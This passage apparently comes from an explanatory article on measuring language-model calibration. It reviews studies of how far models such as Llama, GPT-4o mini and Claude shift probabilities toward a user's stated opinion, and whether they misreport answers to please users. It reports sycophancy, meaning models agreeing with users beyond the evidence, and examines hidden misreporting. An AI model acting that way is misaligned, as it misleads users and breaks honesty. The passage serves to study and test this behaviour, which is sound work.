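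Token probabilities can disagree with a model's explicit answers too. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of statistics implying that a hospital worker called Sam had an 11% chance of anxiety and a 15% chance of burnout. In a multiple-choice question, the model gave the correct 11% almost 100% of its token probability. In an ordinary conversation, it first named anxiety as Sam's most likely condition, then calculated figures showing that burnout was more likely. The opening words were less reliable here, since the model's own calculation contradicted them.

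### When the user has an opinion

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants, can bias probabilities without affecting their average. Suppose the evidence warrants 50%, the users are only guessing, and a model gives 60% to those who expect the event and 40% to those who don't. If the two groups are equally large, the errors average zero. But the user's opinion predicts the errors, so a tester could use it as W. A benchmark whose prompts contain no user opinions would not detect this bias.

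An opinion can also be evidence, and a rational forecaster should respond to it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate responding to evidence from deferring to the user. They asked for each probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger's opinion, and with the user's opinion. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds toward the opinion.

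| Model | Stranger's opinion | Extra shift for user's opinion | Total shift | Where the total would take 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |

The last column also shows how accurate the opinions would have to be to justify the shift. If users are right about yes-or-no questions 60% of the time, their opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the correct shift is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. GPT-4o mini's total shift would then be almost exactly right. The two Llama models look much more sycophantic, because their estimates shifted a lot in response to users' opinions but not strangers'. This isn't conclusive, since a user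 may know more about the situation than a stranger.

Atwell and colleagues treat stated probabilities as a model's behavioral commitments, without assuming that they match an inner state. The answer a model gives when the user offers no opinion is therefore a baseline, not a more accurate measure of the model's belief. The researchers also calculated the probability each model should have given, based on its own prior and likelihoods. When a model had updated too little and the user's opinion pushed it further, its error usually fell. This is partly arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is too low brings it closer to the target unless it overshoots.

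Training Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers cut the extra shift for users from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for strangers rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had mostly stopped distinguishing users from other people. The total shift for users fell only to 0.78.

Shapira and colleagues tested more directly whether models say what users want to hear. They gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. An expert's claim swayed the models most often, followed by a user's claim, then an unsupported claim from a neutral third party. In one experiment, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken claim had about the same effect in both cases.

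If the models had been hiding their real answers to please the user, they should have been more accurate in private. They weren't, which favors poor inference over misreporting as the explanation. This isn't conclusive, because a habit of agreeing learned from approval might persist when there is nobody to please. Both versions of the prompt also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have removed the motive to please the user in both.

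Shapira and colleagues also found that models less swayed by users were less swayed by good evidence too. On questions that included some the models had initially answered incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

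These experiments counted changed answers, so they can't show whether a model shifted its probability by the right amount. In another part of the study, the prompt stated how often a source had been right before, and the models followed more accurate sources more often. A tester could combine these stated track records with BASIL's design by asking for probabilities on yes-or-no questions. A source that is right 80% of the time warrants a shift of 1.39 in log-odds, the same as the dark cloud. A model that shifts further for a user with that record than for a stranger with the same record is giving weight to who is speaking. If the extra shift disappears when only a private grader will see the answer, misreporting is the more likely explanation.
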